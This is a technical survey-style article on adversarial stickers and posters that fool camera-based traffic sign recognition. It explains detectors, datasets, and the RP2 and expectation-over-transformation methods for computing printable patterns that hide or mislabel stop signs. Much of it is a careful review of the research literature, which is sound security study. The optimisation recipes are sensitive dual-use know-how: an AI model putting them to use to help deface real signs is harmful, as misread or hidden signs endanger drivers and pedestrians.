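# Adversarial stickers and posters against traffic sign recognition

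## How a camera system reads a traffic sign, and what an attacker can change

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) finds and identifies traffic signs in images from a car's forward-facing camera. The result may appear as a dashboard icon or set off a warning, and in partly self-driving cars it can also help decide when to slow down or stop. Neural networks now do most of this recognition, and since 2017 researchers have shown that a printed pattern on a sign can make such a network misread or miss the sign. Similar patterns can make a network report a sign where there is none. Some of these patterns are full-size printed sheets, and others are a few black and white stickers that a passing driver would take for graffiti.

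Camera-based sign recognition is common among major car brands. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023. They found direct evidence that at least 13 use a windscreen camera to recognise signs. This count of brands doesn't show how many cars on the road have the feature.

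The European Union requires a related function, intelligent speed assistance, which displays the current speed limit and reacts when the driver exceeds it. According to the European Commission (2021), all new vehicles must have it from 7 July 2024. Carmakers may use a camera, map data or both to determine the limit. But under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), a numerical limit on a real sign should take precedence over any other information in the car, so in principle a misread sign overrides a correct map. The regulation also lists vandalised and manipulated signs among the reasons why the driver remains responsible for the speed. Its approval tests use only signs without significant damage.

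### From camera frame to dashboard

A distant stop sign is tiny in a camera's image. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2026) report in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* that a sign 200 m away can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels. Its width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so the same sign is about 20 pixels wide at 100 m and 100 pixels wide at 20 m. Most of the growth happens just before the car passes the sign.

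Carmakers keep their networks secret, but YOLO v2, a detector that several stop-sign attacks have targeted, is public. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how the detector turns a frame into labelled boxes. The network divides the frame into 19 × 19 = 361 cells and produces five candidate boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all, most of them on road, sky or trees. Each box has a position, a size, a box confidence (the probability that it contains any object) and a probability for each of the 80 kinds of object the network can label.

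The software then multiplies the box confidence by the highest class probability. If a box on the stop sign has a confidence of 0.9 and a "stop sign" probability of 0.95, its score is about 0.86. A neighbouring box that covers only the edge of the sign might score 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The software discards every box that scores below a threshold. Eykholt and colleagues report a threshold of 0.1 for their experiments and a default of 0.25 for YOLO v2. A low threshold makes a sign harder to hide, because the attacker has to reduce the score further, but it also lets through more boxes on things that are not signs.

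Several boxes usually remain on the same sign, and the software identifies duplicates by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes 40 pixels square, one of them shifted 10 pixels sideways, share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. IoU is also used in training. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), which introduced YOLO, defined box confidence as the probability of an object times the IoU between the predicted box and the true one. Low confidence can therefore mean that there is no object or that the box fits the object poorly.

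Camera systems rarely decide what to show the driver from a single frame. At 50 km/h a car covers the last 100 m before a sign in about seven seconds, so a camera running at 16 frames a second captures more than a hundred frames. Blur, glare or a passing lorry can make the label change from one frame to the next. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a system for small in-car computers that combines readings from several frames. A tracker links the boxes in successive frames into one sign, a second network names the sign, and the system takes the most frequent label among the last five readings. Once a label has enough votes and a high enough average confidence, the system locks it, and only strong contrary evidence will change it. The voting and locking raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over frame-by-frame reading.

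Mishra and colleagues also report that leading sign-recognition models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on video than on still images, even with signs that nobody had attacked. They used a standard score that counts a box as correct only if its IoU (intersection over union) with the true box is at least 0.5. Any count of an attack's successes should be reported alongside the models' failure rate on unattacked signs.

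Some cars on the market keep a detected sign in memory even longer, until they have driven past it. Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorisation. After these steps, the stop-sign icon appears on the dashboard. An attacker who disrupts recognition in only a few frames may not change anything that the driver or the car acts on.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a survey of the field, Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) thought that LiDAR (ranging by laser) could not compensate for errors in sign reading, which can run on camera images alone. In the Qualcomm system, however, Lazar and colleagues use LiDAR to help find signs at long range, because signs have a retroreflective coating that returns laser light strongly. This should make it harder to hide a sign from the system, but it presumably helps much less when the system finds a sign and then misidentifies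 it.

### Classifiers, and two kinds of detector

YOLO v2 is a detector, which finds objects in a whole scene, draws a box round each and labels it. A classifier only assigns one label to an image that has already been cropped to the sign. *DARTS* (Sitawarin et al., 2018) uses a simple pipeline that finds and crops possible signs before passing them to a classifier. A geometric routine searches the frame for circular edges, and the software crops and resizes whatever it finds. The classifier then labels each crop, and the software discards the crop as a false alarm if the confidence is too low.

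Researchers debated the difference between classifiers and detectors early on, because the first well-known sign stickers, made with an algorithm called RP2, targeted only classifiers. Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, argued that attacking a detector is a very different task. A detector has to find its own box and cannot place it very accurately, so the pattern reaches the network at varying scales and offsets. Eykholt and colleagues agreed in 2018 that detectors are harder targets, but showed that they can be attacked. An attacker targeting a classifier can assume that a sign is present, centred and of a fixed size, and only has to change the label, whereas one targeting a detector must control box confidences and class probabilities for all the boxes in the scene. As the car moves, the sign also shifts from one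 grid cell to another, so the pattern has to work in each one.

Attacks on classifiers can also matter for cars. The system that Mishra and colleagues built uses a detector only to locate signs, then passes the cropped images to a separate classifier with 41 sign categories. A sticker that fools such a classifier would make the system misread the sign, provided the detector still produces a usable crop. Pavlitska and colleagues found in 2023 that attacks on classifiers still predominated in the literature.

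Detectors are either one-stage or two-stage. YOLO is a one-stage detector, which runs one network over the image once to get both boxes and labels. The original version processed 45 frames a second. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a two-stage detector in the same year. Its first stage places nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at each of roughly 2,400 positions in the image, and scores each box for whether it contains an object. In training, a reference box counts as an object if its IoU with a true box is above 0.7 and as background if its IoU with every true box is below 0.3; most of those in between are not used. About 300 proposals go on to the second stage, which labels them and adjusts their edges. The whole process ran at 5 frames a second. An attacker can target either stage, since the first may fail to propose a sign and the second may fail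 to label it.

Both designs are more than ten years old, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still sorts detectors this way, though it adds that the accuracy gap in favour of two-stage models has narrowed considerably. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call the YOLO family the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, but their company, Ultralytics, makes several YOLO versions. Most YOLO models still remove duplicate boxes by non-maximum suppression, while the newest learn to output one box per object and skip that step.

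### What an adversarial perturbation is

Write $x$ for the image as a list of pixel values, $f$ for the network and $y$ for the right label, so that $f(x) = y$. An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$, computed by the attacker, for which

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{while} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon .$$

Here $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is the budget, the largest change the attacker allows. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the simplest recipe for finding one, the fast gradient sign method:

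$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla J(x)).$$

$J$ is the network's error on the correct label. Its gradient $\nabla J$ shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the error, and the attacker changes each pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction.

A toy classifier shows how tiny changes add up. It takes an image with 1,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, sums the results, and outputs "stop" if the total is above zero. One picture of a stop sign scores 0.15. The attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by 0.0002, so all 1,000 together lower it by 0.2, to −0.05. The classifier no longer outputs "stop", although each pixel changed by only 2% of its range.

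If a sticker limits the attacker to 100 of the 1,000 pixels, each of those pixels must change by more than 0.15 to flip the label, whereas 0.015 was enough when all 1,000 could change. Real networks are more complicated than a simple sum, but they respond to small changes enough like one for the same method to work. The tradeoff between area and strength also roughly holds, so a pattern that covers less of the sign tends to be more conspicuous.

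### Why paper is harder than pixels

A digital attacker can directly edit the pixel values that enter the network, which someone with a printer and a roll of tape cannot do. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), which introduced RP2, describes what changes for a physical attacker.

The attacker can change only the surface of the sign, whereas digital methods alter the whole image, including the background. The background also shifts as the car moves, and the camera's view of the sign changes with distance, angle, light and weather. A single printed pattern has to work under all these conditions.

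Cameras also lose fine detail. If a sign 75 cm wide, about the size of an American stop sign, spans 10 pixels in the image, each pixel averages over a patch 7.5 cm across, and small dots blur into flat colour. The near-invisible changes used in digital attacks mostly vanish at this resolution, while large changes with strong contrast survive.

Printing also introduces error, because printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen and they alter the colours they do reproduce. Eykholt and colleagues show this in their 2018 paper with a digital image beside a photograph of its printout.

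So physical attackers generally try to make their changes to a sign look unremarkable rather than invisible. The RP2 stickers imitate graffiti, on the theory that people who see defaced signs every day will ignore this one.

### The attacker's choices

An attacker first decides how much of the sign to cover. In a poster attack, a printed sheet covers the whole face of the sign or replaces the sign. In a sticker attack, one or more printed patches cover only part of it. A poster lets the attacker change far more pixels. Stickers are quicker to put up and leave most of the real sign visible, which makes passers-by less likely to suspect tampering but also leaves many of the features the network can use to recognize the sign.

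Attacks also differ in their effect. A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there. Some papers, including Eykholt and colleagues', call these "disappearance" and "creation" attacks. Within a single frame, hiding a stop sign requires pushing every box on it below the threshold, because one remaining box is enough for a detection, while inventing a sign requires only one box above the threshold. Wang and colleagues mention missed signs and speeding as dangers of hiding attacks, and unexpected emergency braking as a danger of appearing attacks.

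An attack that makes the system mislabel a sign it has detected can be untargeted or targeted. The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the system gives any wrong label. A targeted attack requires $f(x+\delta) = y^{*}$ for one label $y^{*}$ chosen in advance, such as the "Speed Limit 45" that Eykholt and colleagues wanted in place of "stop" in 2017. Because this requirement is stricter, success rates for the two kinds are not comparable. A targeted attack is also closer to what a saboteur would want, since a stop sign misread as a yield sign may still slow the car.

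Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's structure and weights and can compute the gradient directly. Eykholt and colleagues chose this setting for RP2 because an attacker might reconstruct a close copy of a car's network by reverse engineering, and because anyone designing a defence should test it against a powerful opponent. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the structure nor the weights. The attacker can send the network many inputs and learn from its outputs, or compute the pattern on a surrogate model, a different network to which the attacker does have access, and hope that it transfers to the target. Wang and colleagues regard transfer as the most realistic threat to cars on sale, because commercial sign-recognition systems are closed and no general method exists for reverse-engineering them.

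## The sign datasets and the models trained on them

Because carmakers keep their networks secret, most published attacks target networks that researchers trained themselves on public image datasets. The dataset determines which labels a network can give, and so which mistakes an attack can cause. Attack research has relied on very few datasets. Pavlitska and colleagues tabulated 19 attacks in their 2023 survey, of which 13 used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Five used LISA, an American dataset, and three used COCO, a general set of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object, including the stop sign.

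| Dataset | Country | Contents | Sign classes | Can train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Germany | 51,840 cropped signs | 43 | classifiers |
| LISA | United States | 7,855 signs in 6,610 frames | 47 | both, but mostly used for classifiers |
| Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset | worldwide | 100,000 street scenes | 313 | both |
| COCO | no single country | general photographs | 1 | detectors |
| ARTS | United States | 36,187 signs | 175 | both |
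| TSRD | China | 5,998 signs | 58 | classifiers |

### Cropped signs

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues made GTSRB from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in 2010 (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). They kept 30 images of each physical sign, taken as the car drove towards it, so the 51,840 images show only about 1,700 different signs. They put all 30 images of a sign in the same set, either training or test, so that the test set would not contain near copies of the training images. Each image shows one sign with a narrow margin, and the smallest are 15 by 15 pixels. Because GTSRB has no street scenes, it can be used to train a classifier but not a detector. The Institut für Neuroinformatik's companion set for detection, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* (2013), has only 900 scenes.

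About a third of the signs in GTSRB are speed limit signs. In a 2011 competition on the dataset, this imbalance led a simple linear classifier to mistake other round signs for speed limit signs. Attacks that try to make a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign may benefit from a similar bias.

UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* contains signs ranging from 6 by 6 to 167 by 168 pixels, and some of its frames are greyscale. Its labels include each sign's position, so researchers could use it to train a detector, but attack papers have mostly used cropped LISA signs to train classifiers. The dataset has many examples of some signs and very few of others, so Eykholt and colleagues used only the 17 most common of its 47 types.

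ARTS, the University of Vermont's *Automotive Repository of Traffic Signs*, also covers American signs, with far more classes than LISA. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares ARTS with 21 other sign datasets, including a small Chinese one, listed as CTSRD, that appears to be TSRD. The paper also merges many of these sets with images from the internet into a new dataset, TS-1M. It has 1,267,558 cropped signs in 454 classes, including altered copies that enlarged the collection by about 30%. Its benchmark tests networks on rare signs, tiny crops and signs from unfamiliar countries, but not on attacks.

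### Whole scenes

For attacks on detectors, the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset is the closest public match to what a car's camera records. In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019) chose street photographs from around the world, taken with cameras from more than 200 manufacturers. Annotators drew boxes round every sign they could find in 52,453 images. The other 47,547 have only partial labels, which software copied from nearby images. Each physical sign appears only once in the fully labelled part, whereas GTSRB and LISA include repeated images of the same sign.

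Of the 257,543 boxes in the fully labelled part, only 82,724 carry one of the 313 class labels. Another 85,122, about a third of the total, mark signs that were too small, too blurred or too hidden for a person to classify. It is hard to tell from GTSRB and LISA how common such signs are on real roads. The patch benchmark *REAP* (2022) uses scenes from an older Mapillary collection and labels the signs with a classifier trained on this dataset.

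COCO has a more basic limit, because the stop sign is its only traffic sign. A pattern on a stop sign can hide the sign from a detector trained on COCO or make the detector report another kind of object, but it can't make the detector report "Speed Limit 45", which isn't one of its labels. In attacks that Pavlitska and colleagues review, one team got a detector to label a stop sign as a vase, and another aimed for "person" and "sports ball", which resemble a stop sign in shape and size. Success against a COCO detector is therefore evidence that a sign can be hidden, but little evidence of whether a car would mistake it for a different sign. A COCO detector also never has to distinguish a stop sign from a yield or no-entry sign, as a car's system must.

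Recent checks have found errors in some of these labels. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, a September 2026 audit, reviewers judged 6 of 200 sampled COCO labels (3%) to be certainly wrong, though the sample was small and covered all kinds of object. Errors at this rate could obscure a small difference between two detectors, but they can't explain an attack that works in most frames. The faults in GLARE, a dataset of signs photographed in sun glare, are more serious. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) found that GLARE has only one labelled sign per image even where several are visible, so correct detections of the others would count as errors. The boxes around a single sign also differ between consecutive frames filmed from a stationary car.

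*Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) describes INTSD, a newer dataset with bounding boxes that covers 41 classes of Indian traffic signs at night. Its creators verified the labels three times and added the 3.12% of signs that the annotators had missed. INTSD includes pictures of tampered signs, which could help researchers compare computed adversarial patterns with ordinary damage.

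### LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN

The best-known sticker results come from two small classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues built for their 2017 experiments. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns such as edges and corners, and a final layer that turns these into a score for each of 17 signs. It labelled 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN follows a larger published design, in which the early layers also feed directly into the final decision, and it labelled 95.7% of its test images correctly.

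That wasn't a strong result even then. In the 2011 competition that Stallkamp and colleagues report, the best linear classifier scored 95.68%, the network GTSRB-CNN was modelled on scored 98.31%, the average person 98.84% and the winning group of networks 99.46%. GTSRB-CNN made about two and a half times as many errors as the network it copied. More recently, Zhao and colleagues trained 19 networks on TS-1M with every German image left out, and 16 of them still scored between 94% and 95% on GTSRB.

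The comparison with 2011 is not exact, because Eykholt and colleagues had changed the data. They had no German stop signs for their physical experiments, so they replaced the German stop signs in GTSRB with American ones from LISA, in both the training and test images. The two countries' stop signs are nearly identical, but the stop-sign images now came from American cameras and all the others from a German one. GTSRB-CNN could in principle have learned to recognise stop signs partly by image quality, which would make its recognition of them fragile. However, the network correctly labelled 99.4% of 181 stop-sign photographs the team took themselves, so it can't have depended much on LISA's cameras. Still, attack success rates on GTSRB-CNN may not hold for the same design trained on the original GTSRB.

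Image size also affects how to interpret an attack's success rate. Attack papers commonly shrink each cropped sign image to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. Each letter of STOP is then only a few pixels wide, while a large sticker is still easy to see.

Shrinking also removes much of the effect of distance. A sign is 32 pixels wide at about 60 m, going by the sizes the Qualcomm researchers report for their long-range camera. At any shorter distance, the software shrinks the crop to the same 32 pixels, so the classifier gets nearly the same image at 5 m as at 12 m. It is therefore much easier for a sticker to fool a classifier at both distances than to fool a detector at both, because the detector receives the sign at different sizes.

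LISA-CNN also has only 17 labels, and it has to assign one of them to every crop, including a defaced sign that a real system might reject as unreadable. With so few alternatives, a spoiled image is more likely to get the label the attacker wanted. By comparison, the classifier that Ertler and colleagues trained on Mapillary images has 313 sign labels, one more for "other sign", and a separate output for whether the crop shows a sign at all.

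### The 2024 retest

Later attack papers kept using these two classifiers, usually each on its own dataset, so nobody could tell whether a high success rate came from the attack, the network or the images. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) separated these factors in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* by training eight network designs on both LISA and GTSRB with the same training settings. LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and CNN-STN were standard in sign research; CNN-STN has a built-in step that learns to straighten and centre the sign. The other five were general-purpose image networks: ResNet18, EfficientNet-B0, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2. The LISA version had 6,834 images in 16 classes, and all images in both datasets were 32 by 32 pixels.

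All eight designs classified unattacked test images with 99.3% to 99.9% accuracy on LISA and 96.1% to 99.4% on GTSRB. LISA-CNN reached 99.7% on LISA, compared with 91% in 2017, so its simple design did not cause the earlier, lower score. The LISA scores may overstate accuracy, though, because the dataset has multiple images of the same physical signs. Unless the split keeps all images of a sign together, some test images will be near copies of training images.

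The team then computed two kinds of white-box, targeted patterns. "Inconspicuous" patterns used only white, grey and black marks that could pass for graffiti or dirt. "Visible" patterns had fewer restrictions and could be colourful.

The first tests were digital, on a stop sign and a "30" speed limit sign. The inconspicuous attack was meant to make LISA-trained networks read the stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". GTSRB-CNN gave that label with 80% confidence and CNN-STN with 89%. ResNet18, DenseNet and EfficientNet also gave it, but with only 31%, 35% and 47% confidence, so a system that discards uncertain readings might have ignored them. The visible pattern raised the confidence of two of these three, ResNet18 to 89% and DenseNet to 90%. MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both attacks. On GTSRB, the attacks that had worked on the standard networks could not be reproduced on the general-purpose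 ones, but these results are harder to interpret because the GTSRB-trained networks also tended to misread unaltered signs.

For the physical test, the team printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them from far away. They called this a "drive-through", though it involved no car. The success rates count only readings that matched the attacker's chosen label:

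| Network design | Training data | Inconspicuous | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | LISA | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB-CNN | LISA | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| CNN-STN | LISA | 0% | 0% |
| LISA-CNN | GTSRB | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | GTSRB | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | GTSRB | 0% | 100% |

(The paper's text puts CNN-STN's failures the other way round, with the attack working in three of four cases, but its discussion of "poor results" fits the table.)

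The inconspicuous attack's success rate against LISA-CNN fell from 100% when the model was trained on LISA to 1.7% when the same architecture was trained on GTSRB. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that LISA's smaller size explains the difference. The 2.7% success rate against GTSRB-CNN trained on GTSRB is also surprising, since RP2 stickers had fooled the 2017 version in most frames. The substituted stop signs could account for some of that gap, and so could the attack method, because RP2 also used photographs of real signs under different conditions, while the 2024 method used only simulated changes.

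Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the standard networks are easier to attack than the general-purpose ones in both digital and physical tests. Their physical tests can't support this, because they printed patterns only for the three standard networks. Their digital tests do support it, but they used the same group of attack settings for all eight designs, and a network that resisted might have been fooled by a pattern tuned for it. A 0% success rate also doesn't mean that the network read "stop", since the attack counts as a failure if the network gives any wrong label other than the target.

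LISA-CNN trained on LISA looks unusually easy to fool, so a new attack that works only on that model shows very little. The evidence that GTSRB-CNN is unusually easy to fool is weaker, because it resisted printed attacks well when trained on GTSRB. Three of the five general-purpose networks also misread the altered stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in the digital test, so the weakness is not limited to the two classifiers from 2017.

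## How a printed perturbation is computed

Eykholt and colleagues computed the 2017 stickers with a method called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). It starts with the easier problem of fooling a network on a single digital image, then adds a term for each way the attack can fail when it moves from the computer to the road. Many later sign attacks reuse some of these terms.

### A single image

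With $\theta$ standing for the classifier's weights, the attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that produces the target label $y^{*}$:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_\theta(x+\delta)=y^{*}.$$

This is hard to solve directly. The condition gives no credit for nearly flipping the label, so it offers no clue about which pixels to change next. Eykholt and colleagues replace it with a loss $J$, a number that shrinks as the network's output gets closer to the target, and minimise a sum:

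$$\underset{\delta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \lambda\|\delta\|_p + J(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y^{*}).$$

A common choice for $J$ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the target label. If that probability is 0.05, the loss is 3.0, and if it is 0.9, the loss is 0.1. A larger weight $\lambda$ penalizes large changes more heavily, so the team raised it when they wanted only a subtle change to a right-turn sign.

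The software then follows the gradient of this sum in many small steps towards a chosen wrong label. The fast gradient sign method also follows a gradient, but takes a single step away from the correct label.

### Averaging over many views

A pattern tuned to one picture often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimising the average result over many simulated views, a method they called expectation over transformation (EOT). Write $x'$ for the altered image and $t$ for a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, drawn from a range $T$ that the attacker chooses. EOT looks for

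$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big].$$

$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}$ means the average over transformations, and $P$ is the probability the network gives the target label. The last term measures the difference $d$ between the altered and original images after the transformation, as the camera would see them. It is impossible to average over every possible view, so the software draws a new sample of views at each step. For their 3D-printed objects, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views, at least eight of them new each time.

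In a toy example of the averaging, an attacker can add ten units of contrast to a sticker, as fine dots or broad bars. Each unit of dots adds 3 to the target label's score from 5 m, but only 1 from 15 m, where the dots start to blur, and nothing from 30 m, where they merge into flat grey. Each unit of bars adds 2 at all three distances. The classifier switches to the target label at a score of 15.

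| Sticker | 5 m | 15 m | 30 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dots, tuned to 5 m | 30 | 10 | 0 | 13.3 |
| All bars, tuned to all three | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

An attacker who optimises only at 5 m will choose the dots, which score 30 there against 20 for the bars but do not flip the label at the other two distances. Averaged over all three distances, a unit of contrast adds (3 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1.33 to the score if it goes into the dots and 2 if it goes into the bars, so following the gradient of the average moves all the contrast into the bars.

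Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 ordinary images, varying the scale from 0.9 to 1.4 and the rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, along with position, brightness and noise. On average, the network gave an altered image the target label in 96.4% of random views. Their best-known physical result is a 3D-printed turtle, which a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. They found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger, more visible change. EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen range.

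That last limit matters for signs because the ranges in published attacks can be narrow. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which places patches along a sign's edge, samples rotations of up to 15 degrees, brightness from 0.8 to 1.2 times normal and scale from 0.9 to 1.1. If the pattern starts from a view at 20 m and the network receives the sign without resizing, this scale range covers distances of about 18 to 22 m. The scale range matters less for a classifier that shrinks every crop to the same size. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) records how large a sign appears at different distances up to 20 m and optimises over those sizes.

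*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) measured how much EOT contributes. The researchers built 3D models of real scenes from photographs, attached a computed patch to an object in each model and rendered it from thousands of camera positions. Without EOT, the patches failed from almost every view except the one they started from. Geometric changes such as rotation, perspective and scaling accounted for most of the benefit, while patches trained only on blur, noise and image compression succeeded in close to 0% of views at most distances and angles. Widening the transformation ranges helped up to a point, after which the gains became inconsistent.

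### Simulated views or photographs

RP2 also averages over views, some of which come from real photographs. Eykholt and colleagues photographed signs at different distances, at different angles and in different light, then used software to crop the photographs at random, change their brightness and distort their geometry. They argued that physical effects are complex and that purely synthetic transformations may miss some.

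Athalye and colleagues objected that this approach requires taking and processing many photographs for each new pattern, which could be resource-intensive or even infeasible. It also doesn't extend easily to 3D objects, where the link between the printed surface and the final image is more complicated. *DARTS* similarly argues for simulation because an attacker then needs only one high-resolution image of the sign, so the attack requires few resources.

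Neither 2017 paper computed the same sticker both ways, so they don't settle the question. The turtle shows that a crude simulation can be good enough, but its simulated camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3 units. When a car approaches a sign from 40 m to 5 m, the distance changes by a factor of eight.

Yuan and Zhang's results offer some support for the worry about missing effects. They photographed printed patches in seven real scenes and compared the success rates with those predicted by pasting a flat, transformed patch into an image. At less than 1 m and more than 45 degrees off centre, the flat method predicted 60% success and their 3D model predicted 0%, while the real rate was 0.2%. But cameras on cars capture most signs from more than 3 m away, and there the 3D model did no better than the flat method. For nearly head-on views at that distance, the real rate was 25%, while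 the flat method predicted 14% and the 3D model 42%.

When Eykholt and colleagues extended RP2 to detectors in 2018, they simulated rotating and moving the sign in software, because placing the pattern correctly on a varied set of real photographs had made the algorithm more complicated.

### Keeping the pattern on the sign

The single-image problem allows the software to change any part of the image, including the sky behind the sign. RP2 prevents this with a mask $M_x$, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the network's input. Multiplying $\delta$ by the mask, pixel by pixel, erases every change where the mask is zero. A mask that covers the whole octagon produces a poster, and one with two horizontal bars produces a pair of stickers. The attacker can also shape the mask like graffiti so that the result passes for it.

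Eykholt and colleagues noticed in their trials that an attack's success depended on the mask's position. They suspected that a network relies on some parts of a sign more than others, so they looked for the weak areas in two passes.

The first pass uses a mask over the whole sign and measures the size of the change with the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Changing one pixel by 0.8 gives the same norm as changing four pixels by 0.2 each, so if one pixel affects the label even slightly more than its neighbours, concentrating the change there achieves the same effect with a smaller norm. This leaves most of the sign untouched, with marks on its most sensitive regions. The attacker uses these marks to decide where the stickers should go.

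The second pass computes the pattern again, using a mask to limit it to those regions and the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The single-pixel change still has a norm of 0.8, but the four smaller changes together now have a norm of only 0.4. The $L_2$ norm therefore penalizes a broad pattern that fills a sticker less than a few isolated dots, which would be useless on paper.

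The map shows what one network is sensitive to, so a position chosen from it may work poorly against another network. Later teams automated the search for a position. Pavlitska and colleagues describe attacks from 2019 and 2021 that use attention maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the network's output.

The masked pattern also has to move with the sign. If photograph $i$ shows the sign tilted and at half size, an alignment function $T_i$ tilts the pattern and shrinks it to half size before the software adds it to the photograph. Otherwise the optimisation would be working on a sticker fixed relative to the camera instead of the sign. Somebody first has to work out the sign's position and orientation in a real photograph. In a simulated view, the software applies the same transformation to the pattern as it did to the sign.

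### Colours a printer can reproduce

To keep the pattern within the printer's range of colours, Eykholt and colleagues add a non-printability score (NPS), which they took from an earlier attack on face recognition that used printed eyeglass frames:

$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'|.$$

$R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the pattern, and $P$ is the set of colours the printer can produce. For each colour $\hat p$ in the pattern, the software multiplies the distances from $\hat p$ to all the printable colours. It then adds up these products across all the colours in the pattern.

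If a printer can make only black (0) and white (1), a pixel's score is its distance from black multiplied by its distance from white. A grey pixel at 0.4 scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, a nearly black one at 0.1 scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and a pure white one scores 1 × 0 = 0. The product is zero whenever the colour exactly matches a printable one. Adding the distances instead would give 1 for every shade, so the score could not distinguish printable colours from unprintable ones.

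A long list of colours can make the product so small that the penalty has almost no effect unless the attacker scales it up. With 30 printable colours, each at a distance of 0.5, the product is about one billionth. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, a 2025 paper on shop cameras, replaces the product with a plain distance to the printable colours, averaged over the patch.

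NPS does less to account for the way printers alter the colours they can reproduce. *TRAP* (2026), an attack with printed patches on models that control robots, trains a small neural network on a photograph of a printed colour board. The network predicts how each digital colour will look when printed and photographed, so the optimisation works with realistic colours from the start. Athalye and colleagues' printer produced colours that varied from one print to the next, so they included random colour shifts among the EOT transformations instead of trying to predict the error. They multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. They expected that a better printer or a finer model of its colours would have let them use a smaller perturbation.

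It is unclear how much a limited palette weakens an attack. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) attributes the failure of printed patches to NPS, after they never raised a network's "stop sign" confidence above 0.5. But the printer would also have altered a patch with unprintable colours, so the failed prints alone can't show that NPS was the cause. Yuan and Zhang varied the weight on NPS from zero to five times their usual setting and saw almost no difference. They rendered these patches without printing them, so their test could show whether restricting colours weakens an attack, but not how much it helps when a patch is printed.

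Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) made the most careful comparison in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, a study of roof decals designed to hide vehicles from drones. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then optimised one decal with the measured colours and another with an evenly spaced set, keeping the 17 other recorded settings the same. In simulation, the measured colours made the decal more effective against three of six networks that label every pixel of an image and less effective against two of four detectors, though neither decal did much against any detector. The printed decals had no detectable effect.

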